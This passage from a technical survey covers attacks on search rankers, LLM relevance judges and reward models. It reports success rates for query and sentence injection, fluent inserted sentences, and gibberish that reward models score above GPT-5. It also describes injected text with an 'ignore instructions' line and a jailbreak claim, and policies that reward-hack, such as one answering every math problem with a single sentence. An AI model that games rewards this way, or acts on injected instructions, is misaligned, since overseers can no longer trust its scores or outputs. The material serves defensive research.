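All three got past the filter and kept most of the attack's success. The filter's setting helped the attacker, because any large web collection contains some genuine text that looks improbable, and a filter that keeps all of it will also let through a good deal of adversarial text. A stricter filter would catch more, but it would also remove genuine pages. MLM swaps point to the same weakness, since they produce fairly readable text without a fluency term.

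The length filter worked better. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, an adapted attack that penalised long vectors reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries after filtering. Older attacks got close to 0%, but 9.6% is still far below what GASLITE achieves on this model with no filter. Long vectors were much of the reason the attack worked, so avoiding them made it much less effective, whereas gibberish was mostly a by-product of the search. The length filter doesn't help a cosine retriever, such as the one in the unified study, because the attacker gains nothing from a long vector.

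Attacks fail to carry over between models, which suggests combining retrievers. A system that required a passage to score well under both Contriever and BM25 would have rejected the passages that Zhong and colleagues wrote for Contriever. An attacker who knew about the combination could add the query's words to the passage, which requires no gradients and very little computation.

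## Attacks that insert sentences or the query

Content injection adds new text to a passage or response without changing the existing words. A single insertion is often enough, and because the attacker doesn't have to search for the right tokens, the attack needs neither gradients nor thousands of scored attempts.

Suppose someone wants to show an advertisement for diet pills to people who search for "how long do eggs keep in the fridge". The inserted words are in bold.

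| Attack | Host text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence injection | a relevant passage | Eggs keep for three to five weeks in the fridge. Store them in the carton. **Slimwell pills melt fat overnight.** |
| Query injection | the advertisement | **how long do eggs keep in the fridge** Slimwell pills melt fat overnight. Order today. |
| Keyword injection | the advertisement | **long eggs keep fridge** Slimwell pills melt fat overnight. Order today. |

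In sentence injection, the attacker inserts a message into a relevant passage, which scores high because of the relevant text around the message. In query injection, the attacker starts with a text that carries the message and inserts the query to raise its score. Keyword injection inserts the query's main words instead, like the keyword stuffing that spammers used on early search engines.

To inject a query, an attacker has to guess roughly what people will search for. To inject a sentence, the attacker can instead copy a passage that already ranks well and add the sentence to it. The copy may then rank for the same queries as the original.

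### How often simple insertions work

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested these attacks on five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two large language models acting as relevance judges. They also wrote the unified study, with a third co-author. The main tests used queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks. Each retriever ranked the manipulated passage against all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, and each reranker ranked it among 100 passages found by BM25.

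For query and keyword injection, the host was either a random passage or a "scrambled" one, a string of random words. For sentence injection, the host was the passage that the model under test scored highest for the query. Each cell below gives the percentage of attempts that ranked first, then the percentage in the top five. All query insertions in the table are at the start of the host.

| Model | Query once, random host | Query three times, random host | Query three times, scrambled host | Unrelated sentence at start | Unrelated sentence at end |
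|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrievers** | | | | | |
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 43.5 / 74.6 | 2.5 / 34.2 | 6.8 / 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 38.6 / 73.4 | 8.7 / 56.3 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| E5-base (fine-tuned) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 46.8 | 22.7 / 53.4 | 9.9 / 66.4 | 23.1 / 83.7 |
| E5-base (unsupervised) | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 47.8 / 72.2 | 3.5 / 33.2 | 15.9 / 53.8 |
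| Arctic-base | 0.6 / 4.3 | 16.3 / 42.5 | 30.5 / 63.3 | 8.9 / 56.1 | 14.0 / 83.9 |
| **Rerankers** | | | | | |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 | 0.4 / 62.5 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 32.8 / 65.6 | 0.4 / 57.3 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 42.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 | 7.2 / 74.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 |

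**Repetition.** A single copy of the query seldom puts a random passage first, but three copies do so in 12–29% of attempts. Keywords work less well. On BGE-base, three copies of the keywords put a random passage first in 6.6% of attempts, against 17.5% for the full query. Repeating unrelated sentences has the opposite effect. Two such sentences at the start lower the fine-tuned E5's top-five rate from 66.4% to 39.2%.

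**Host text.** When each contains three copies of the query, scrambled text ranks first more often than a real passage on every model except MiniLM, possibly because a real passage has its own topic that competes with the query and scrambled text has none. This result is more important for understanding the models than as a threat, because scrambled text can't carry an advertiser's message.

Inserting the query generally raises a passage's ranking most at the start, while inserting an unrelated sentence lowers it least at the end. The models may give extra weight to a passage's opening, which would explain both results. Unsupervised E5 is an exception, ranking a random passage first 22.1% of the time when the query is at the end and 6.8% when it is at the start.

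Bigger models aren't reliably safer. MonoT5-large resists unrelated sentences better than MonoT5-base, but BGE-large is easier to fool with them than BGE-base.

The TREC queries also make query injection look weaker than it can be. Inserting one copy of the query into a random passage makes MonoT5-large rank it first less than 5% of the time on these queries. The rate is 85.2% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, 98.9% on climate claims, and 74.6% on FiQA, a collection of financial questions. Tamber and Lin suggest that claims are easier to exploit than questions. Repeating a claim, unlike repeating a question, does make a passage appear to give the searcher something relevant, namely support for the claim. Given the high rate on FiQA, this is at most part of the explanation.

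An attacker can do even better by starting with a passage that already ranks near the top. Adding the query once to the fifth-ranked passage moved it to first place 54.6% of the time on BGE-large and 71.1% on MonoT5-large.

### When a high rank is a mistake

MS MARCO passages average 3.5 sentences, so a passage that answers the query usually still does after an attacker inserts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement. A model that judges only relevance could reasonably keep that passage in the top five, even though the user would see the advertisement.

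The attacker adds the injected copy to the collection without removing the original passage, so the copy ranks first only if it outscores the original. On the fine-tuned E5, this happened in 23.1% of attempts when the sentence was at the end of the passage.

The content of the inserted sentence had little effect on ranking. Tamber and Lin also inserted sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, and compared them with random sentences of similar length. On all five retrievers, passages with hateful sentences ranked first slightly more often than those with random ones.

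Attackers can also have a language model write a host passage instead of searching for a good one. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o for perfectly relevant passages of about 100 words and put an unrelated sentence at the start of each. These ranked first in 15–39% of attempts on the retrievers and 25–54% on the rerankers, far more often than injected passages from the collection. Some of this increase probably comes from the set-up, since a newly written passage doesn't have to outrank a clean copy of itself.

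### Language models as judges

A relevance judge is a language model that reads a query and a passage and writes a grade. Tamber and Lin used a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A passage graded 2 may contain an answer that is unclear or surrounded by extraneous information.

Query injection almost never worked on the judges. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o never gave full marks to a passage that began with the query, however many times the query was repeated. Llama-3.1 8B did so in less than 1% of cases. Generative models seem to distinguish repeating a question from answering it.

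The models did much worse with sentence injection. GPT-4o gave full marks to 53.2% of relevant passages with an unrelated sentence at the start and 30.6% with one at the end. Llama-3.1 gave full marks to 22.6% with the sentence at the start. Adding a second sentence raised GPT-4o's rate slightly, to 55.7%.

Tamber and Lin also report how often the judges gave at least a 2. GPT-4o did so for 97.9% of passages with a sentence at the start. This is a poor measure of failure, and the rate of full marks is more useful, because a 2 is the correct grade for a good answer surrounded by irrelevant text.

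The weakness has also appeared in GPT-5.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Tamber and colleagues set its reasoning effort to high and gave it a passage about the causes of an enlarged heart chamber. The passage opened with a demand, partly in capitals, to print a call to kill all humans. GPT-5.1 didn't follow the instruction, but it graded the passage 3. This one example shows that the failure is still possible, but it doesn't show how common it is.

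### Base models in the unified study

The unified study extended sentence injection to reward models. For each text, Tamber and colleagues made 100 versions with an unrelated sentence placed at the start, middle or end, and another 100 in which a language model blended the sentence into the text. For query injection, they made three versions of each text with the query placed in it and one with the query blended in.

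| Base model | Sentence injection: score rises | Query injection: passage ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever (110M) | 31.2% | 4.31% |
| Reranker (0.6B) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Reward model (3B) | 2.33% | not applicable |

The sentence-injection figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The unified study counts any rise in score as a success, while the 2025 paper measures the passage's final rank. A passage can lose some of its score and still stay in the top five. On MiniLM, an unrelated sentence at the start left 62.5% of passages in the top five, but only 0.4% ranked first. The first-place rates also differ from the new figures, because the 2025 paper inserted sentences into each model's highest-scoring passages, whereas the unified study used every passage with a relevance grade of 3. A passage with a middling score may have more room to rise.

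Both papers use the same criterion for query injection, but they insert the query into different kinds of passages. The unified study used passages that TREC assessors had graded irrelevant to the query. Because assessors mostly grade passages that a search system has returned, many of the irrelevant ones are probably closer to the query's topic than a random passage.

A success rate of 4.31% is low for one attempt, but each attempt takes almost no effort. If attempts were independent, 20 passages would give the attacker about a 59% chance of taking first place. The true figure is lower because some queries are harder to attack than others and the attempts are not independent.

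The reward model is much harder to fool with an unrelated sentence. This may be because of its training, since people comparing two answers are likely to mark down one that includes irrelevant text. Search training data, by contrast, may seldom include both a good passage and a spoiled version of it with a different label. But the result comes from only 100 responses, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the 2.33%.

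In one failure, the chosen response politely refused to help build a generator of racial slurs. Tamber and colleagues added an opening line with a statement about ignoring instructions and a message about being jailbroken, and the reward model scored this version higher than the original. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on far more preference data, had failure rates of 0.46% at 1B parameters, 0.56% at 3B and 2.01% at 8B.

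### Fluent sentences written for the ranker

A bare query in the middle of an advertisement looks odd to a reader. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write insertions that look more natural. Their method, CRAFT, adds one sentence of about 20 tokens to the passage the attacker wants to promote.

To collect training examples, they gave a language model a query, the target passage and the top five search results, and asked it for candidate sentences. Each sentence had to include at least five key terms from the query and the search results, or close equivalents, without containing or answering the query. They inserted each candidate at several points in the passage, ranked the resulting passages with the MiniLM reranker, and had the language model improve on the best attempts for up to five rounds.

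They then fine-tuned two other language models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, on the most successful sentences from 800 queries. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation to train the models to generate sentences that put the passage in the top ten rather than ones that left it just outside.

The table shows how often the better of the two CRAFT models got a passage into the top ten. The first figure is for passages that MiniLM originally ranked between 51 and 100, and the second is for the bottom five of 1,000.

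| Ranker | MS MARCO queries | TREC 2019 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 44.5% / 22.2% | 79.5% / 56.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6B) | 27.6% / 4.6% | 53.7% / 26.5% |
| RankZephyr (7B) | 19.0% / 5.6% | 41.1% / 23.5% |

CRAFT's attack carries over surprisingly well to Qwen3-Embedding, a dense retriever, and RankZephyr, a language model that reads a list of passages and ranks them. HotFlip's gibberish passages almost never worked on a second retriever. CRAFT's sentences use ordinary words related to the query, which any competent ranker has learned to treat as evidence of relevance.

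Bigdeli and colleagues say CRAFT needs no access to the target ranker after training, but their procedure for new passages still uses a ranker to choose the best sentence and position. An attacker could use a public ranker for this, and the results on the other models suggest that it would often work.

A perplexity filter would not help detect CRAFT's inserted sentences, because the passages containing them had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 42.5, slightly lower than the originals' 45.1.

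### Does a reranker protect the retriever?

A poisoned passage normally has to get past both the retriever and the reranker, so the reranker might catch what the retriever misses. There is good evidence for this when the attacker has planned only for the retriever.

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a black-box attack that sends repeated searches to the target system and trains a surrogate retriever on the results. The attack then collects documents relevant to the query, picks five representative ones, and joins each to the attacker's document. Finally, it replaces words with synonyms, using the surrogate's gradients. This takes far more work than simple injection.

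For documents that originally ranked below 1,000, SentAttack reached the retriever's top ten 34.9% of the time. Joining the documents without synonym swaps succeeded 4.5% of the time, and synonym swaps alone 15.6%. The reranker then pushed most of the successful documents back down. In this group, only 4.9% were in the top ten of the 100 reranked documents, fewer than a random order would put there. The reranker was therefore a strong defence for these documents, although Wei and colleagues cite those still in the top ten as evidence that the attack remains effective after reranking.

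*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks changed the final answers of a retrieval-augmented system, with and without a reranker. The attacker tried to make a language model give a particular wrong answer. On Natural Questions, a MiniLM reranker fine-tuned on ordinary data reduced the success rate of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AS fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, but that of a plain disinformation attack fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%.

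As part of the defence, Yang and colleagues also appended the target question to every candidate document before reranking, which removed the advantage of the poisoned documents that already contained it. They attribute the protection to the reranker detecting that an inserted question doesn't fit the surrounding text. Tamber and Lin's results cast doubt on this, because their MiniLM reranker put random passages with a single inserted query in the top five 36.9% of the time. The appended questions, or the extra training on same-domain data, may account for much of the protection.

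Yang and colleagues also designed an attack to get past both the retriever and the reranker. Each poisoned document begins with the question, which helps it get retrieved. A language model writes the rest, a confident, tightly focused paragraph that opens with the wrong answer and adds plausible supporting details. If the attacker has the reranker's parameters, the attack also changes about 1% of the text, character by character, to raise the reranker's score for the document. They report strong results even with a single poisoned document.

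A reranker offers little protection against sentence injection. The host passage is relevant, so both the retriever and the reranker tend to rank it highly. When an unrelated sentence was added to the end, all four rerankers that Tamber and Lin tested kept the passage in the top five at least 88% of the time.

### Detecting injected text

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers, both built on the small language model ModernBERT-base, to recognise all three kinds of injection. The classifiers differed only in the sentences used for sentence injection, which were random ones from MS MARCO for one and hateful ones from ToxiGen for the other.

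The MS MARCO classifier did well on most collections. It missed 1% or less of the passages with random sentences in six of the seven test sets, but 8.9% on TREC-COVID, a collection of research on the disease. The ToxiGen classifier was less dependable:

- It missed between 12% and 26% of passages with random sentences, which it had not seen in training.
- It missed more than 10% of query injections on SciFact and on climate claims, although both classifiers had the same training for query injection.
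- It wrongly flagged 12.6% of genuine passages in FiQA, possibly because the forum posts there contain coarse language.

The classifiers seem to have learned partly what normal writing looks like in their training data, so when the subject or style changes, they miss more attacks and flag more genuine passages. In a large collection, even a low false-alarm rate flags many genuine passages. The better classifier flagged 1.2% of genuine MS MARCO passages, or about 106,000. If an attacker has added only a handful of passages, nearly everything the filter removes will be genuine.

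Tamber and Lin also tried a more careful prompt for GPT-4o, instructing it to give 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content and not to give 3, the top grade, to passages with random, unrelated content. On the 2019 TREC queries, the share of passages with hateful sentences that received a 3 fell from 24.0% to 0.9%. For passages with random sentences, it fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, so some still received the top grade despite the explicit instruction. GPT-4o's grades on ordinary passages also moved further from those of human assessors, with the average error rising from 0.56 to 0.64 points. Tamber and Lin tested this prompt only on the TREC queries, so its performance in other domains is unknown.

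In these tests, the attacker pasted in a sentence without adapting it to the surrounding text, which is the easiest kind of injection to detect. CRAFT's sentences are on topic, and Bigdeli and colleagues found that a spam filter flagged the resulting passages about as often as the originals.

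## Attacks that optimise against a reward model

A policy in RLHF is a stronger adversary than an outsider attacking a search engine, because it can write any text and training makes it write more of whatever scored well. Even a small training run involves many attempts. Tamber and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 128 prompts at every step. Their warm-up of about 32 steps made up 5% of the run, which implies about 640 steps and 328,000 scored responses in total. Their edit-based attacks could use up to 131,072 evaluations on a single text, but the search started over for each new text. A policy keeps what it has learned, so a trick that works on one prompt can spread to all the others.

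Papers on the weaknesses of reward models report several kinds of results that are easy to confuse. If a paraphrase reverses the ranking of two responses, the score depends on wording as well as quality, but nobody has necessarily exploited this. Building a string of gibberish that outscores a good answer shows that a search can find high-scoring nonsense. Neither result shows that ordinary training would lead a policy to exploit these weaknesses. Testing that requires training a policy in the usual way and checking whether its answers improve along with its scores.

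### Same meaning, different score

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the response pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes follow a template, such as putting quotation marks round every text. Others imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, paraphrases and errors in transcribed speech. The rest are specific to code, mathematics or safety. Most changes apply equally to both responses, so any loss of style should affect both.

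Wu and colleagues tested ten models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Seven output a score, and three are generative models that name the better of two responses. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the ten before and after each change. The last of the four is generative. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | URM 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
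|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Chosen response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
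| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 86 → 89 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Comment "bad" on the chosen program, "good" on the rejected one | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

Replacing letters with look-alikes does the most damage of the changes applied equally to both responses. A Cyrillic "е" looks like a Latin one but has a different character code, so the tokenizer probably splits familiar words into rare pieces. The reward models then do little better than guessing. A policy can't gain much from this, though, because the change makes good and bad responses equally hard for the model to score.

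The swapped answer formats are more worrying because they shift rewards in a consistent direction. In the RewardBench mathematics problems, every chosen response puts its final answer in a box and every rejected response puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the rewards for correct solutions fell and those for wrong solutions rose. A policy could exploit this by learning to put its answers in a box. Comments on code also shift rewards in a consistent direction. Adding a one-word comment to the end of each line doesn't change what the program does, but it is enough to make most of these models prefer the broken program.

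Some of the other changes are poor tests of robustness. One encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, and a model that fails this test may just be bad at ciphers. The test's example prompt also wrongly describes the shift as 13 places. QRM, a model near the top of the leaderboard, started at an oddly low 71% on many of the tests and rose to 83% when Wu and colleagues added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". These results seem to reflect a problem with how the model was set up more than its robustness.

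The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a benchmark ranking is a poor guide to which model will stay accurate when its inputs are altered. *RM-Bench*, another benchmark, tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore style. Of the nearly 40 models tested, even state-of-the-art ones averaged only 46.6% accuracy, below chance, when style favoured the incorrect response.

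Wu and colleagues designed all their changes by hand, without looking at any model's scores. They expected attacks that learn from the scores to do more damage.

### Gibberish found from scores alone

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, built such an attack and called it TOMPA, short for Token Mapping Perturbation Attack. It trains a language model to produce nonsense that a reward model scores highly, using only the scores. Each round of training has five steps:

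1. The attack policy, an ordinary chat model, writes eight responses to a prompt from a real user.
2. A fixed table replaces every token in each response with another token.
3. The reward model's tokenizer turns the new tokens into text, which is now gibberish.
4. The reward model scores this text as an answer to the original prompt.
5. The training algorithm makes the policy more likely to write the original responses whose gibberish versions scored best.

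The replacement in step 2 is the main idea because a chat model nearly always writes fluent text, so a search that starts from one would mostly try readable answers. The table lets the policy keep writing as usual while the reward model receives only gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of table. One is a random shuffle of the vocabulary. For the other, they took the token numbers produced by a model from one family and looked them up in the vocabulary of another, where the same number stands for a different piece of text.

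The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is also common in ordinary training. It compares each response only with the others for the same prompt. If $R_i$ is the score of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. This lets the attack start from very low scores. For example, if there were four responses instead of eight, with scores of −20, −18, −18 and −16, the mean would be −18 and the standard deviation 1.41. The last response would get an advantage of +1.41, so the algorithm would reinforce it despite its low score.

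The targets were two 8B models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. One was built on Llama and ranked first on RewardBench 2, and the other was built on Qwen. After training on 10,000 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 100 new prompts. An attempt succeeded if the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Success | Qwen-based model: mean score | Success |
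|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. The Llama-based model gave this response a score of 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

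Random tokens score badly, so being gibberish is not enough to earn a high score. The table is not enough on its own either, since before training, shuffled responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. The attack succeeds because training finds rare high-scoring patterns among an enormous number of possible texts. HotFlip does much the same for retrievers, but TOMPA needs no gradients from the target model.

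A response can lose its high score when its end is cut off. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from one of the attacks on the Llama-based model to different lengths. The average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below the average for GPT-5's answers, but over 30 at the full 2,048. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to length, but the ending could matter just as much, since cutting a response also removes its ending and the policy was only ever scored on complete responses.

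A simple filter might stop one version of the attack. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, and this version replaced every token ID past the end of Llama's vocabulary with the last valid one, apparently a reserved token that never appears in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues' example repeats the token's name over and over, so a developer could strip it out before scoring. But the shuffled version left special tokens unchanged and scored even higher. A perplexity filter would probably catch the responses from both versions, at least until an attacker added fluency to the training objective.

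### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, usually in mathematics, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the whole response one score. Scoring each step is meant to reward a policy for sound reasoning as well as for a correct final answer. Training still requires a single number for each solution, so the developer has to choose how to combine the step scores.

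Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two families of these models in *Reward Under Attack*. The Skywork models estimate, at each step, the chance that the solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score. For the Qwen models, which are designed to detect the first error, they used the lowest step score.

The choice between the last-step and minimum rules determines where an attacker can add text to raise the score. Suppose a flawed solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The last-step rule gives it 0.3 and the minimum rule gives it 0.2. If the attacker appends a step that scores 0.95, the last-step score rises to 0.95, but the minimum stays at 0.2 because each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so an appended step cannot change the earlier scores.

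Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to find 100 tokens that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. They put the tokens at the end for Skywork's models, but between the question and the solution for Qwen's, where the tokens could affect the steps that followed.

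| Process reward model | Rule | 2024 solutions (optimised) | 2025 solutions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | last step | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | last step | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | minimum | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack worked extremely well on the smallest model, and the same tokens also worked on new problems. These tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

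Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the minimum rule, arguing that raising one step's score lowers others. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Skywork's 7B model uses the last-step rule and its score barely rose either, so size or training could explain much of the difference. The attack on Qwen also ended with a lower score than it started with, so the attacker would have done better to add nothing. This may reflect a weak search as much as a robust model. A fairer test would score the same model's steps under both rules. The averages are also noisy because each set has only eight solutions. Qwen's starting score was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other.

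**Training a policy.** Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the process reward model's scores. With Skywork's 1.5B model as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. A policy this small would struggle with AIME problems under any reward, so the reward model's failure lies in the rising reward rather than the low accuracy.

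To see what the policy had learned, they reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions had averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641. After rewording, the trained policy's fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning. A solution with more steps, or with confident but false claims, would also keep its score after rewording.

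With Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is as high as it can be. The minimum rule encourages this behaviour, because every further step could lower the score and the rule does not require the solution to reach an answer. A check on the final answer would have caught this.

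Their tests without any optimisation gave more mixed results. Rewording a solution changed both families' scores by only 0.01–0.02 on average, so these models seem much less sensitive to paraphrase than the ones in reWordBench. But removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning, which seems too strong for Qwen's model because it clearly detects some errors.

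### Do size and better data help?

Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models that differ in size but had the same training data, so comparing them gives a rough test of the effect of size. The rows for edit attacks give the success rate, then the average number of steps, counting each failure as 512 steps.

| Attack | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
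| HotFlip swaps | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| MLM swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Sentence injection | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model is by far the most robust to all three kinds of edit. HotFlip needed fewer steps against the 8B model than against the 1B model, so a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. Three models are too few to establish the general relationship between size and robustness. Size also isn't the only difference between them, since the two smaller models start from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1.

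Sentence injection succeeded more often as the models got larger, but this trend is weaker than it looks. The 1B and 3B models had almost the same success rate. For the 8B model, each of the 100 responses had 200 versions with an inserted sentence, so two responses that failed in every version could alone produce a rate of 2%.

Other studies don't settle whether larger reward models are more robust. Skywork's 7B process reward model was far more robust to optimised tokens than the 1.5B version, but in reWordBench, misleading comments cut a 70B model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

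The evidence that better data helps is stronger. As with random edits, HotFlip needed far more steps against the 3B model (308 on average) than against the unified study's own base reward model (93.8). The models' training data differs in both amount and quality, so it isn't clear which matters more.

Even so, good data did not protect against TOMPA, whose outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers every time on the 8B Llama-based model. Edit attacks on the same model took more than 160 steps on average to raise a bad answer's score above a good one's. These attacks change a particular bad response a little at a time, while TOMPA can use any text. A model can therefore be fairly hard to fool with text that resembles ordinary responses and still give absurd scores to text that is very different.

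### What ordinary training can reach

TOMPA leaves out the penalty that RLHF normally includes to keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. In Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, the objective appears as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

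Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under this policy, a piece of gibberish $g$ is more likely than a fluent answer $f$ only if its extra reward makes up for how improbable it was to begin with:

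$$r(x,g)-r(x,f)\;>\;\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g\mid x)}$$

Whether the penalty rules out gibberish depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model assigns a log-probability of −300 to the fluent answer and −10,000 to 2,048 tokens of gibberish. The gibberish then needs $9{,}700\beta$ more reward than the fluent answer to offset the penalty. With $\beta=0.01$, that is 97 points. TOMPA's best responses beat GPT-5's by about 26 points, so the penalty would rule them out. With $\beta=0.001$, they would need only 9.7 points, and the gibberish would win. Repetitive gibberish may also be more probable than in this example, because a language model soon starts to predict a repeating pattern.

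Besides the penalty, another obstacle is that training can reinforce only what the policy writes, and a fluent model will never write a particular 2,048-token string of gibberish by chance. TOMPA removes both obstacles by setting $\beta$ to zero and turning the policy's fluent text into gibberish before the reward model scores it. Its results therefore show how badly a top-ranked reward model can fail, but not that a normal training run would find the same texts. A policy could still reach strange text gradually if every small change along the way raised its score.

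The faults that ordinary training exploits tend to be closer to normal writing. Wang and colleagues sort them into four levels:

- **Features:** the policy exaggerates surface qualities that tend to go with high scores, such as length, flattery or neat formatting.
- **Representation:** it takes a shortcut to an acceptable answer, for example by guessing and then making up the reasoning.
- **Evaluator:** it learns the blind spots of the particular reward model or judge and writes for them.
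- **Environment:** it interferes with the scoring itself, for instance by rewriting the tests that its code has to pass.

The policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained fit the first three levels better than the last, since they could only write text. The KL penalty is a weak defence against this kind of attack. A longer or more flattering answer is still quite probable under the reference model, so the penalty for it is small.

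Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking mainly by compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound proof and a made-up one can get the same score, and the policy learns to produce whichever is easier. This explains the shortcuts well, but it doesn't by itself explain why gibberish would score far above a good answer. For that, the model must be badly wrong about texts unlike any it was trained on. The survey also discusses this second cause, describing how optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the training data barely covered. A penalty that keeps the policy near normal text helps much more with this problem than with compression.

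## Training losses that make a scoring model harder to fool

Adversarial training means training a model on manipulated inputs so that they no longer mislead it. The standard formulation puts one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta,x')\Big]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of versions of the input $x$ that an attacker could produce, and $L$ is the training loss. The inner maximization finds the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss.

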